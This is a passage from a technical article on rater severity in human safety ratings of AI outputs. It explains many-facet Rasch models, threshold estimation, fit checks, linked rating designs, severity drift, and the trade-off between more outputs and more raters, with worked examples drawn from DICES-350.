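The basic version uses the same thresholds for all raters and criteria. Analysts can relax this in three ways. If thresholds differ by criterion, "Unsure" can mean one thing for misinformation, where a rater may be unable to check a fact, and another for insults. If they differ by rater, each person can use the scale in their own way. The most flexible version has separate thresholds for each combination of rater and criterion.

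Rater-specific thresholds can capture a rater's tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, which a severity estimate does not reflect. For example, two raters could both have a severity of zero, but the first has thresholds at −1 and +1, while the second has thresholds at −3 and +3 and so uses the middle category more.

| | No | Unsure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater, output at −2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
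| First rater, output at +2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Second rater, output at −2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Second rater, output at +2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The second rater scores harmless outputs higher than the first rater does and harmful outputs lower, so no single severity value could describe both differences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this tendency to use the middle of the scale by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. A larger standard deviation means more use of the middle. (One sentence in their paper mistakenly links avoidance of the extremes to closely spaced thresholds.) One of their 15 raters had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the AI models.

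Estimating more thresholds requires more data. Thomas Eckes, in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), repeats Linacre's guideline of at least 30 ratings for each rater, criterion or thing rated, and at least ten in each category. In the most flexible version of the model, every rater would need to use every category ten times on every criterion, but few raters will answer "Yes" ten times to a question about a rare harm.

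The extra thresholds may also not change the results much. In *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analyzed an exam in which 15 judges rated 287 candidates in histotechnology, the preparation of tissue for the microscope. Giving each judge personal thresholds doubled the range of the severity estimates, but the candidates' rankings with and without personal thresholds correlated at 0.998. These judges had trained thoroughly, but crowd workers rating chatbots may vary more in how they use a scale.

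### Estimation

The original estimation method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates the values of θ, s, δ and τ that make the actual ratings most probable. Winsteps' *Calculating estimates*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, describes making a quick approximation and then refining it repeatedly.

The approximation can start from raw proportions. In DICES-350, 61 of 104 raters called the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree unsafe. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, the odds are 61 to 43, and the reply's starting value is ln(61/43) = 0.35 logits. A rater's starting severity comes from the proportion of outputs they flagged.

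The program then puts these values into the equation to predict every rating, and adds up the predictions for each output, rater and criterion. If a rater flagged 40 of 100 outputs but the program predicted 30 flags, its estimate of the rater's severity is too low. A standard correction divides the difference by the sum of p(1 − p) over the rater's 100 ratings, where p is the predicted chance of a flag. If that sum is 18, the estimate rises by 10/18 = 0.56 logits.

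The program corrects the values for the outputs and criteria in the same way, and adjusts the thresholds until the predicted number of ratings in each category matches the actual number. Each correction changes other predictions, so the program repeats the cycle until the totals match and the values barely change.

The ratings alone do not determine a zero point. If an analyst added 1 to every rater's severity and subtracted 1 from every output's harmfulness, the probability of each rating would stay the same. Analysts therefore set the average severity to zero, do the same for the criteria and thresholds, and leave the average harmfulness of the outputs unconstrained. A rater at zero is as severe as the average rater in that study, but this does not show that the average is the right standard of harm. The raters also need enough overlap in what they rate for the program to place them all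 on one scale.

The standard error of each estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the same sum of p(1 − p). For the rater above, it is 1/√18 = 0.24 logits. For the lynching reply, it is roughly 0.2 with all 104 raters but 0.9 with five. A 95% interval from five raters would run from about −1.5 to 2.2 logits, which corresponds to a 19% to 90% chance that an average rater flags the reply.

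Outputs with unanimous ratings cause a further difficulty. If no rater flags an output, the ratings become more probable the lower its θ, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity and the program has to substitute a finite value. Unanimous ratings also provide no information about which raters are more severe. When harm is rare and panels are small, most outputs will have unanimous ratings, and the severity estimates will depend on the few outputs on which raters disagreed.

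Joint maximum likelihood is also biased. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a guide to the method, explains that the number of unknowns grows with the sample, so more data does not remove the bias. The worst case is two raters and one yes-or-no question. Suppose Ana is one logit more severe than Ben. In 73% of their disagreements, Ana is the one who flagged the output, however harmful it is. The method places each disputed output midway between the two raters. To match the 73%, it has to put Ana one logit above the midpoint and Ben one logit below, so it estimates a gap of two logits, double the true one.

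Winsteps' *Estimation considerations* says that the bias is often smaller than the standard errors and becomes negligible with longer tests and larger samples. In Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!*, Linacre adds that in 40 years he has seen it matter only for paired data. He also notes that a common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, has its own bias if the analyst assumes the wrong distribution for the things rated. His defence works for long exams, but a safety dataset with one question and two ratings per output is close to paired data. Niu and colleagues used a marginal method for their DICES analysis, and the free R package documented in CRAN's *Estimation and Diagnostics for Many-Facet Measurement Models* (2026) offers both joint and marginal estimation.

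### Adjusted scores

Few people outside the field think in logits, so analysts convert θ back to the original scale. They put the output's θ into the equation with average rater severity and average criterion difficulty, and calculate the expected rating. Rasch analysts call this adjusted score a "fair average". The output at 0.5 has an adjusted score of 0.62 on a yes-or-no question. Raters at +1 would flag the same output 82% of the time, and raters at −1 would do so 38% of the time.

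Eckes applied the model to 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two of the 18 raters differed in severity but gave almost the same average grade, 3.45 and 3.48, because the more lenient one had weaker essays to mark. Given essays of average quality, they would have averaged 3.15 and 3.94. The model adjusts essay scores in the same way. One essay went to the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to the second-highest grade. Its adjusted score was 4.84, which rounds to the highest. Adjusting changed the final grade of 53 essays, or 17%, always by one level.

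In a crossed design, where adjusting for severity leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, an output's θ depends only on the total of its ratings. If only the most lenient rater on a panel flags output X, and only the most severe rater flags output Y, the model gives X and Y the same θ because each has one flag from the same panel. Many people would take the lenient rater's flag more seriously. That flag is more surprising under the model, but this affects only the checks on fit.

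An adjusted score is the expected rating from a rater of average severity, whereas a universe score is the average rating from all acceptable raters, so the two are also not quite the same. Suppose half the raters have a severity of +2 and half −2, and an output has a harmfulness of −3. A rater with a severity of zero would flag it 5% of the time, but the severe half would flag it 27% of the time and the lenient half 1%, an average of 14%. For rarely flagged outputs, the adjusted score can greatly understate how often raters would flag them.

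### Checking the fit

The estimates are useful only if the ratings roughly follow the model. Most checks start from residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ratings. The rater at +1 had a 0.82 chance of flagging the output at 0.5. If that rater passes it, the residual is −0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.82 × 0.18) = 0.384, gives a standardized residual of −2.1. By one rule of thumb, no more than about 5% of standardized residuals should be above 2 or below −2, and in the essay data 5.1% were.

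Two statistics summarize each rater's residuals:

outfit = average of the squared standardized residuals

infit = sum of the squared residuals / sum of their predicted variances

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Outfit reacts strongly to a single very unexpected rating, while infit gives more weight to borderline outputs. Suppose 99 of a rater's ratings fit well, with an average squared standardized residual of 1 and an average variance of 0.16. On the hundredth, the rater misclicks and passes an output that had a 99% chance of being flagged under the model. That rating has a squared standardized residual of 99. It raises outfit from 1 to 1.98 but infit only to 1.06.

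Linacre suggests accepting mean-square fit values between 0.5 and 1.5, and others prefer 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high. High values suggest erratic rating. Low values mean the ratings are more predictable than they should be, as when a rater stays in the middle of the scale, answers every question from one overall impression, or copies a colleague.

A severe rater can still fit the model well. The five DICES raters that Niu and colleagues analyzed had infit values from 0.89 to 1.16, so each applied a fairly steady standard, although the standards differed. A rater who misunderstands the task can also fit well. If provocative users tend to get bad replies, a rater who judges the user's messages instead of the chatbot's will rank the conversations much as other raters do.

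*Separation* compares the spread of the estimates with their standard errors:

separation = true standard deviation of the estimates / typical standard error

separation reliability = separation² / (1 + separation²)

The "true" standard deviation is the standard deviation after removing the part due to estimation error. High reliability is desirable for outputs because it means that the ratings reliably separate more harmful outputs from less harmful ones. For raters, it means that they really differ in severity. Despite extensive training, the 18 essay raters had a separation of 6.42 and a reliability of 0.98.

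Separation depends on the amount of data as well as on the raters. Doubling the number of ratings shrinks the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4 and raises separation by the same factor, even if the raters are no further apart. Niu and colleagues report a separation index of 11.87 and infer at least ten distinct levels of severity, which is impossible with five raters. The index measures how precise the severity estimates are compared with the gaps between raters, not how many groups the raters form.

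Thresholds are *out of order* when the second is lower than the first. With thresholds at −1 and +1, the chance of "Unsure" reaches 58% for an output midway between them. If the two are swapped, the chance never exceeds 16%, and "Unsure" is never the most likely answer. Niu and colleagues found this pattern in DICES and suggest dropping "Unsure" or defining it more clearly. Eckes notes that the model does not mathematically require ordered thresholds, so the pattern does not by itself invalidate the other estimates. Analysts can also check whether outputs in higher categories have higher average θ. If outputs rated "Unsure" were no more harmful on average than those rated "No", raters might be using "Unsure" to mean that they had not understood the conversation.

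*Residual dimensions* are patterns that remain after the model has accounted for harmfulness, severity and difficulty. The model has only one harm scale, so the residuals should look like noise. If the residuals for bias and insults rise and fall together, those two criteria may measure something that the others do not. Analysts look for these patterns with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of criteria that accounts for the most residual variance. A common guideline is to worry if that combination accounts for at least two criteria's worth of the variance.

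Niu and colleagues concluded from this check that their six DICES criteria do not measure a single kind of harm, but the evidence is weak. The strongest pattern accounted for 27% of the residual variance, equivalent to about 1.6 of the six criteria, which is below the guideline of 2 in their own tutorial. They also take an average correlation of −0.14 between residuals as a sign that raters see some harms as opposites, but fitting the model makes each output's residuals roughly cancel out, which pushes the correlations below zero anyway. In addition, one of the six criteria was the overall verdict, which follows automatically from the other answers and so is not independent of them. Their separate factor analysis has the same flaw, since its common factor is almost identical to the overall verdict. Repeating both analyses without the verdict would be a better test of whether the DICES questions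 share one scale.

### Adjusting scores and budgeting error

A team deciding how many raters to hire needs the variance components from generalizability theory, because Rasch severity estimates for the current raters don't directly show how reliable a new panel would be. The Rasch estimates are needed when a team already has ratings and wants to know whether an output scored high only because it went to severe raters, since variance components can't identify those raters.

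Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* reports about 500 serious uses of Facets in 2009, most of them in medicine, where raters act as independent experts and each pass or fail matters. It adds that administrators of large essay tests cared less about correcting individual scores, provided that a generalizability study showed little random error. Safety teams do both kinds of work, because they judge individual outputs for removal or training data and also average thousands of ratings to compare models.

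The variance components also limit what severity adjustment can achieve. In the illustrative example with components of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55, the dependability of five raters was 0.68. If the analyst knew every rater's severity exactly and removed its effect, dependability would rise only to 0.73, the generalizability coefficient. The remaining error comes from interactions and inconsistency, which the basic Rasch model does not correct. Adjustment helps far more when severe raters mostly see one model's outputs.

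Training is the older remedy for differences in severity. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that training does not easily change how judges see things, and that correcting the scores is fairer and more manageable. Eckes's chapter quotes similar advice from the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommends training raters to be self-consistent and using the model to adjust for stable differences between them.

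### Are ratings of the same output independent?

The many-facet model treats every rating as a separate piece of evidence about θ. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, argue that this overstates precision. Suppose a student answers five exam questions and 100 markers grade each answer. The markers can measure the quality of those answers very precisely, but five answers are still a small sample of what the student can do. Yet in the many-facet model, the standard error of the student's estimated ability shrinks towards zero as markers are added. Patz and colleagues cite simulations in which the standard errors were much too small with only two raters per question.

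For AI ratings, how much this objection matters depends on what θ represents. If θ is the harmfulness of a whole AI system and raters judge ten of its outputs, the problem is the same as with the student. If θ is the harmfulness of one output on one criterion, more raters do add evidence. With several criteria, the problem partly remains, because extra raters can help settle whether the output is biased or misleading but not how well those few criteria represent harm in general.

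Patz and colleagues' solution, the hierarchical rater model, has two stages. In the first, each answer has an unobserved "ideal rating", the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased rater would give it. This rating depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty through an ordinary Rasch-type model. In the second stage, each rater reports the ideal rating with some error:

chance of rating k is proportional to exp[−(k − ideal rating − φ)² / (2ψ²)]

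Here φ is the rater's bias, which is positive for a severe rater on a harm scale, and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If the ideal rating is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, a rater with φ = 1 and ψ = 0.5 gives a 3 about 79% of the time, a 2 about 11% of the time, and a 4 about 11% of the time. More raters make the ideal ratings more certain, but the standard error of θ cannot fall below what it would be if those ratings were known.

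Patz and colleagues compared the models by simulating three raters grading 500 students on five questions. The true variance in ability was 4. The many-facet model estimated 3.32, with a 95% interval from 2.82 to 3.89, which excluded the true value. The hierarchical model estimated 4.25, with a wider interval from 3.12 to 5.40, which included it. However, they had generated the data from the hierarchical model, which gave that model an advantage. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) also found in simulations that the hierarchical model estimated ability better than a model with no rater terms, but this does not show that it outperforms the many-facet model.

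Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, replies that the right model depends on what role raters are meant to play. The many-facet model is appropriate if they are independent experts, each with their own view of the right rating, because every rating then adds information. If they are "scoring machines" who should all reach the same answer, extra ratings of the same work add no information about the person who produced it. He says that in practice organizations ask raters both to use their expertise and to conform. He also criticizes the second stage for treating raw scores as equally spaced. For a very lenient examiner, the most likely grade can be above the top of the scale.

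Linacre's distinction matters for harm ratings. An ideal rating makes sense when a written policy may settle the question, such as whether a reply promotes a brand. It is harder to defend when people can reasonably disagree, such as about whether a joke is hateful. But treating raters as independent experts does not fully answer Patz and colleagues, because even 100 experts cannot learn how an AI system usually behaves from ten of its outputs. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* addresses this problem without assuming an ideal rating. It adds a term for how each subject departs from their usual level on each question. All raters share that term, so adding raters cannot average it away.

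### Are raters equally consistent?

The basic model allows raters to differ in severity but assumes that they are all equally good at telling more harmful outputs from less harmful ones. Generalized models drop this assumption by multiplying the right-hand side by a *discrimination* value, a, for each rater:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = a × (θ + s − δ − τ_k)

Suppose two raters, both with a severity of zero, answer a yes-or-no question on a criterion at zero. A rater with a = 1 flags an output at +2 with a probability of 0.88 and one at −2 with a probability of 0.12. For a rater with a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so that rater's flags give less information about the output. The generalized model gives the second rater's ratings half as much weight when estimating θ.

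A generalized model gives less weight to raters with a low a. This seems sensible for careless raters, but someone who consistently judges by a different idea of harm can also have a low a, because the scale reflects what the raters have in common. If a few raters recognize a coded insult that the others miss, the model may reduce their influence on the outputs they understand best. The R package's documentation on CRAN warns that a better fit from a generalized model is not an automatic reason to abandon equal weights. Severity can also vary with the content of the output, which calls for interaction terms.

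The newest models relax more assumptions at once. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds a separate measure of how much a rater's severity varies from one subject to the next. It also lets a rating depend on the rater's previous subject, and lets a rater's discrimination change gradually over the session, as it might with practice or fatigue. The paper cautions that a panel of about five raters makes it difficult to learn how raters in general vary.

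### Changing the model or questioning the data

When ratings do not fit the model, Rasch analysts tend to question the ratings, whereas most statisticians look for a better model. Linacre defends the Rasch position in the Winsteps explanation, arguing that the scale is what the analyst wants to measure and that ratings that depart from the model misrepresent it. On this view, the departures may reveal something important, such as bored test-takers or a faulty answer key, but they do not belong in the measurement.

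The argument for the Rasch model rests on invariance. If the data fit the model, the comparison between two outputs does not depend on which raters judged them, and the comparison between two raters does not depend on which outputs they saw. A team needs this property when different people rate different models. A generalized model may fit better, but it loses this simple form of invariance because the difference between two raters then depends on the output. One objection is that invariance is useful only if it holds in the data, and choosing a Rasch model does not ensure that it does.

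In an exam, the testing body can decide what counts as good writing and retrain or remove raters who apply a different standard. Developers who have a written safety policy can do the same. But if they want to know what a varied public finds harmful, removing raters who do not fit the model would improve its fit by excluding some of the people whose views they want to measure. Niu and colleagues argue that disagreement in DICES may reflect legitimate differences in how people see harm. A high infit or outfit value is then a reason to examine the rater's surprising answers before deciding whether to exclude the rater, change the model or rewrite the question.

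## Who rates what: designs that allow severity to be estimated

Correcting for severity requires raters to overlap in what they rate. Without that overlap, a developer may be unable to tell a harmful model from a severe group of raters, however many ratings it collects.

### Two teams and two models

Suppose team 1 rates only model A's outputs and flags 62% of them, while team 2 rates only model B's and flags 38%. Either model A is more harmful or team 1 is more severe. In the Rasch model, the chance of a flag depends on the sum of the output's harmfulness and the rater's severity (taking criterion difficulty as zero). If an analyst adds a constant to the harmfulness of all of A's outputs and subtracts it from the severity of everyone in team 1, the sums don't change, so the predicted ratings don't either.

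The table gives three of the infinitely many explanations, in logits. For simplicity, we assume that all outputs from the same model are equally harmful and all members of the same team are equally severe.

| | Models equal | A worse | B worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of A's outputs | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Severity of team 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmfulness of B's outputs | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severity of team 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
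| Predicted flag rate for A | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Predicted flag rate for B | 38% | 38% | 38% |

All three explanations satisfy the usual constraint that average severity is zero. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) studies a similar additive model for workers and firms and shows that each separate block of data needs its own constraint.

Linacre's program Facets still prints estimates for disconnected data. Winsteps' manual page for the program, *Subset connectedness*, warns that these are one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. The program labels the separate blocks, but standard errors and fit statistics look the same as they would in connected data. Comparisons within a block remain valid. In the manual's example, student 1 is 2.34 logits more able than student 2, who is in the same block. Student 1's apparent lead of 0.54 logits over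 student 11, who is in another block, could be wrong by any amount.

### Crossed, nested and linked designs

DICES-350 has a crossed design. The two-team example is nested because each group of raters sees only its own outputs. A linked design falls between the two, with enough overlap to put all raters and outputs on one scale.

Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* compares three plans for 12 judges and 32 students who each wrote three essays. The crossed plan requires 1,152 ratings, a linked plan requires 180, and a minimal plan requires 96, one per essay. All three are connected, but fewer ratings make the estimates less precise.

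The minimal plan works because each student's three essays go to three different judges, and the statistical model assumes that all three essays reflect one ability. If θ is the harmfulness of a single AI output and each output gets one rating, no two raters are linked. If θ is the average harmfulness of an AI model, raters who judge different outputs from that model are linked, provided the outputs were assigned to them at random. Comparing two AI models therefore takes less overlap than comparing individual outputs. The raters can all see different outputs as long as each rater sees outputs from both models.

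Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had data of this kind. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, although many summaries had only one rater. They could not estimate their joint model, which included an effect for each source of summaries. This may be because each summary has exactly one source, so adding a constant to a source's effect and subtracting it from the quality of all its summaries leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Winsteps describes the same ambiguity for a model that includes both individual students and their gender. A simple remedy is to leave out the source effects, estimate the quality of each output, and then average the estimates for each AI model.

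### Checking the links

To check whether a design is connected, an analyst can start with any rater, mark every output that person rated, and then mark everyone else who rated those outputs. The analyst repeats these steps for each newly marked rater until there is nothing new to mark. If any rater or output remains unmarked, the design is disconnected. The R package mfrmr includes a function that reports disconnected groups of raters and outputs.

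Criteria complicate the check because, when two teams answer the same 16 questions about different outputs, a constant can still move between the estimates of harmfulness and severity. So in a design with three facets, Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* merges two groups of ratings only if they share elements of two facets, such as the same essay topic and the same student.

Teams can run this check on invented ratings before collecting real ones, and should repeat it on the real ratings. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that raters who are supposed to change partners between sessions sometimes don't.

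The Rasch model also gives a finite estimate of the gap in severity between two raters only if each flags some outputs that the other does not. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same 60 outputs. Ana alone flags eight, Ben alone flags two, and they agree on the rest. The estimated gap is ln(8/2) = 1.39 logits, with a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.79. The 50 outputs on which they agree do not affect either figure. If Ana alone had flagged ten and Ben alone none, she would clearly be more severe, but the estimated gap would be infinite.

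A gap of this kind can go unnoticed. Linacre analyzed a set of Olympic skating scores many times but did not notice for ten years why the program needed more than 700 rounds of estimation instead of about 20. The reason was that the ratings showed the top five performances were better than the other 75, but not by how much in logits.

Even a connected design may have links too weak to estimate severity precisely. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) measures a network's strength by how easily removing links would split it, and finds that the accuracy of the estimate for each point depends on how well that point is connected to the rest. Suppose two teams of five raters share a few outputs, and interaction and error together have a variance of 0.55, as in the illustrative example. With one shared output, the estimated severity gap between the teams has a standard error of √(2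 × 0.55/5) = 0.47, nearly as large as the standard deviation of harmfulness across outputs (0.55). The standard error falls to 0.19 with six shared outputs and to 0.10 with 20.

An error in a weak link shifts the harmfulness estimates for a whole block of outputs one way and the severity estimates for its raters the other. This can make it falsely appear that severe raters received milder outputs. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) reports a similar pattern in student-teacher data and attributes it to weak connections rather than to how schools matched students with teachers.

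### Anchors, rotation and random assignment

*Anchors* are outputs that all raters score. In Myford (2000), *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, every rater in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark tapes as well as their normal share. Smaller sets of those tapes also created at least a minimal link between raters. The hate-speech corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol analyzed used shared reference comments for the same purpose.

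*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that when most test-takers get only one rating, a common anchor set gives the smallest standard errors. Errors were smaller still when two raters scored everyone, but few projects can afford that. For harm ratings, the anchors should include borderline outputs that divide the raters.

*Rotation* makes raters overlap as part of their ordinary work. In a clinical exam for UK physicians, two examiners watch each encounter and mark it independently. Examiners at different centres may never work together in one sitting, but a single examiner who later works at the other centre can link the two groups. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) used such links to compare 1,259 examiners over nine sittings.

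Rotation can also link raters in a ring. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 raters scored four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. Every sample got two ratings and all raters were connected, but those on opposite sides of the ring were linked only through about 49 others. In a simple additive model, a comparison between them has about five times the standard error of one between neighbours. A few anchor samples that everyone rates would link distant raters directly.

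*Random assignment* of outputs to raters prevents severe raters from systematically receiving one model's outputs. Differences in severity then add noise to the ratings instead of biasing them, even when nobody estimates severity.

If a team finds after collecting ratings that its design is disconnected, only an assumption can link the separate blocks of ratings. Linacre's *Subsets.txt* gives two options: assume that the groups of raters have the same average severity, or assume that the groups of things they rated have the same average level. When each group of raters rated a different model, the second option assumes that the models are equally harmful, which is what the evaluation was meant to test.

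The first option is reasonable if raters were randomly assigned to teams, but the teams' average severities will still differ by chance. With five raters per team and a severity variance of 0.15, the standard deviation of that difference is √(2 × 0.15/5) = 0.24, and rating more outputs does not reduce it. Winsteps recommends trying both assumptions to see how much the results depend on them. For two models, it would be better for each team to rate some of the other team's outputs.

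### When severity drifts

A rater's severity can change during a project. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten raters grade 134 essays over four days. Each rater graded a quarter of the essays each day, in a different random order from the other raters. Most raters' severity stayed steady, but one became harsher by 0.58 units between the second and fourth days. That is about one logit, because Uto's scale multiplies each unit by 1.7.

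If severity drifts over time, the problem of the two teams returns even when one person rates everything. Suppose all raters judge model A in the first week and model B in the second. An analyst can add a constant to the harmfulness of B's outputs and subtract it from everyone's second-week severity without changing any prediction. Anchors rated only in the first week do not help, because they provide no information about severity in the second. Raters therefore have to rate some of the same anchors in each period.

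Uto's model estimates a separate severity for each rater on each day, but assumes that it usually stays close to the previous day's. In simulations, this assumption improved the severity estimates most when each essay had only two raters. The assumption does not replace anchors or mixed assignments, because if all raters' severity changes together when they move on to model B, Uto's model still cannot separate that change from a difference between the AI models.

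Mixing the models' outputs in random order protects the comparison between them, because a change in a rater's standard then affects both. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators labelled passages from research papers in random order, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on another day. The paper notes that such drift distorts absolute rates more than comparisons between groups of items. A rise of that size would produce only three or four extra "annoying" labels among 80 repeats. The annotator changed two labels to "annoying" on the repeats and none the other way, which is too few to confirm or rule out a change in standard.

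Teams should also watch for careless work, which an adjustment for severity cannot correct. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* also measured runs of identical labels in the Setswana project, where agreement fell over successive batches. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more increased mainly for two annotators, in the batches where agreement fell fastest. Long runs of "safe" are normal when harms are rare, so a team would need to compare raters who received a similar mix of outputs.

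### More outputs or more raters per output?

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one output means one fewer rating of another. Studies of this trade-off have reached opposite conclusions.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommended one rating per item. They studied machine translation, where professional translators mark errors and a formula converts the errors into scores. Their data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 into Chinese. Three raters scored every system's translation of each document. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked whether a second study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

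Rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating each document twice. When the same rater scored all systems' translations of a document, the rankings for German were about twice as stable as without this grouping. Balancing only the number of translations each rater saw from each system helped less, because a rater may be unusually strict on certain documents.

They also tested z-scores, which subtract a rater's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. The gain was modest in well-grouped studies and larger in ungrouped ones. However, z-scores assume that all raters saw equally good work. If each team rated only one model, z-scores would give both models an average of zero and erase any real difference between them.

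Rankings were more stable with an even workload for German and an uneven one for Chinese, where raters agreed more closely about the systems overall but less about individual documents. The Chinese data also consisted of two blocks with no raters in common, but the systems could still be compared because every system appeared in both blocks.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommended far more ratings per item, up to 100 in some cases. They simulated human ratings and the ratings of two AI models meant to match them. Model A's ratings followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's were shifted by a random amount on each item. When they compared the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's ratings and the human ones, they needed at least 25 ratings on each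 of 1,000 items to show that A was better.

Their simulation concerns errors on individual items rather than differences in average harm. Model B's ratings were as likely to be too high as too low, so its overall average was about right and its errors were visible only item by item. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and B's shifts average 0.05 in size. The difference between two averages of five ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.13, large enough to hide a typical shift. With 100 ratings in each average, that standard deviation falls to 0.03.

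The paper also concludes that, for counting the items on which each model comes closer to the human ratings, it is better to have more items and fewer responses per item, but the evidence is mixed. When B's shifts were at most 0.1, the successful design with the fewest total responses for this measure used 100 responses per item on six of the seven datasets.

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as anonymous, with no link between a rater's responses to different items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping that link. They repeatedly sampled conversations and raters from DICES-350, either drawing new raters for each conversation or using one panel for all of them. They then compared a copy of the human ratings, made with newly drawn raters, with a second copy in which they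 had randomly changed 30% of the responses.

For mean absolute error, both methods first reached significance with 1,000 ratings. The best result came from 40 ratings on each of 25 conversations when each conversation had new raters, and from 100 ratings on each of 10 conversations when one panel rated them all. For accuracy, which compares majority labels, the best number of raters stayed at 40.

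The largest panel tested had 100 raters, so the optimum may be higher. Ten conversations would be far too few for most safety evaluations. Ten were enough to reveal the random changes because these could affect any conversation, but a real model may fail only on a few topics that ten conversations would probably miss.

### Why the answers differ

| Treatment of raters | What changes if the study is repeated | What this tends to favour |
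|---|---|---|
| Fixed (Riley and colleagues) | The items and who rates them, within the same small pool | More items |
| Ignored (Homan and colleagues) | Every rating comes from a new anonymous person | Depends on the measure |
| Sampled (Pandita and colleagues, one panel) | A new panel rates all the items | More raters |

A developer gains more from covering new outputs if the same raters will do all future work. But if the result should hold for other raters too, the choice of raters adds error that rating more outputs cannot reduce.

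Even when each rater judges both models, some raters may be harsher on one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from AI judges that favour particular systems. The same applies to human raters, so what matters for this error is the total number of raters in the study, which can be large even if each output gets only one rating.

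### A design for comparing two models

Suppose a developer can afford 6,000 yes-or-no ratings to compare how often models A and B produce harmful outputs. It recruits 60 raters from the population whose judgment it wants to represent, and each gives 100 ratings over two sessions a few weeks apart.

In each session, a rater sees both models' responses to 22 prompts, plus six anchors. The two responses to a prompt appear separately, in random order and without the models' names. No other rater sees those prompts, so 60 raters with 44 prompts each cover 2,640 prompts. All raters see the same anchors, which are mostly borderline outputs from both models, and three of the first session's anchors appear again in the second. The analyst leaves the anchors out of the flag rates because they are not a random sample of outputs.

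The main result is the difference between A's and B's flag rates. Its variance is:

variance of the difference = V(pair)/N + V(gap)/R

N is the number of prompts and R is the number of raters. V(pair) is the variance of a single rater's A-minus-B results across prompts, and V(gap) measures how much raters differ in their average gap between the models. The table assumes that V(pair) is 0.24, half of it from lasting differences between the responses, and that raters' gaps have a standard deviation of five percentage points. These values are made up, so the developer should replace them with estimates from a small crossed pilot before choosing N and R.

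| Use of the 5,280 ratings that are not anchors | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 60 raters, 2,640 prompts, one rater per prompt | ±2.3 |
| 60 raters, 1,320 prompts, two raters per prompt | ±2.6 |
| 10 raters, 2,640 prompts, one rater per prompt | ±3.6 |

With ten raters, doubling the number of prompts would narrow the margin only to ±3.4. Using a separate team of 30 for each model would give a much wider margin, about ±8 if raters' flag rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 15 points, even with raters assigned to teams at random.

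The repeated anchors give 60 × 3 = 180 pairs of answers. If a quarter of the answers change between sessions, as in the bilingual hate-speech study, these pairs can detect a shift of about seven percentage points in the whole panel's flag rate on the anchors, but not a modest shift in one rater. A developer that needs reliable scores for individual outputs should spend more of its budget on repeated ratings of those outputs. In either case, it should store an anonymous rater ID, the session and the order with every rating. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit rater IDs, and without them nobody can later check the links or estimate severity.

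## How far raters differ in severity: measured results

Few studies have measured rater severity on a harm scale. Those discussed here range from five raters to more than 11,000. Differences in severity have to be judged against how much the outputs vary in harmfulness. A one-logit gap between two raters matters a great deal when all the outputs are about equally harmful, and much less when they range from friendly remarks to calls for genocide.

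### The size of the gap

Niu and colleagues drew five raters and 100 conversations at random from DICES-350 and analyzed the raters' 3,000 answers to six questions about each conversation, including the overall verdict. Their published severities run from −0.83 to 1.66. Reversing the sign to match the usage here gives −1.66 for the most lenient rater, who found almost no harm, and +0.83 for the most severe.

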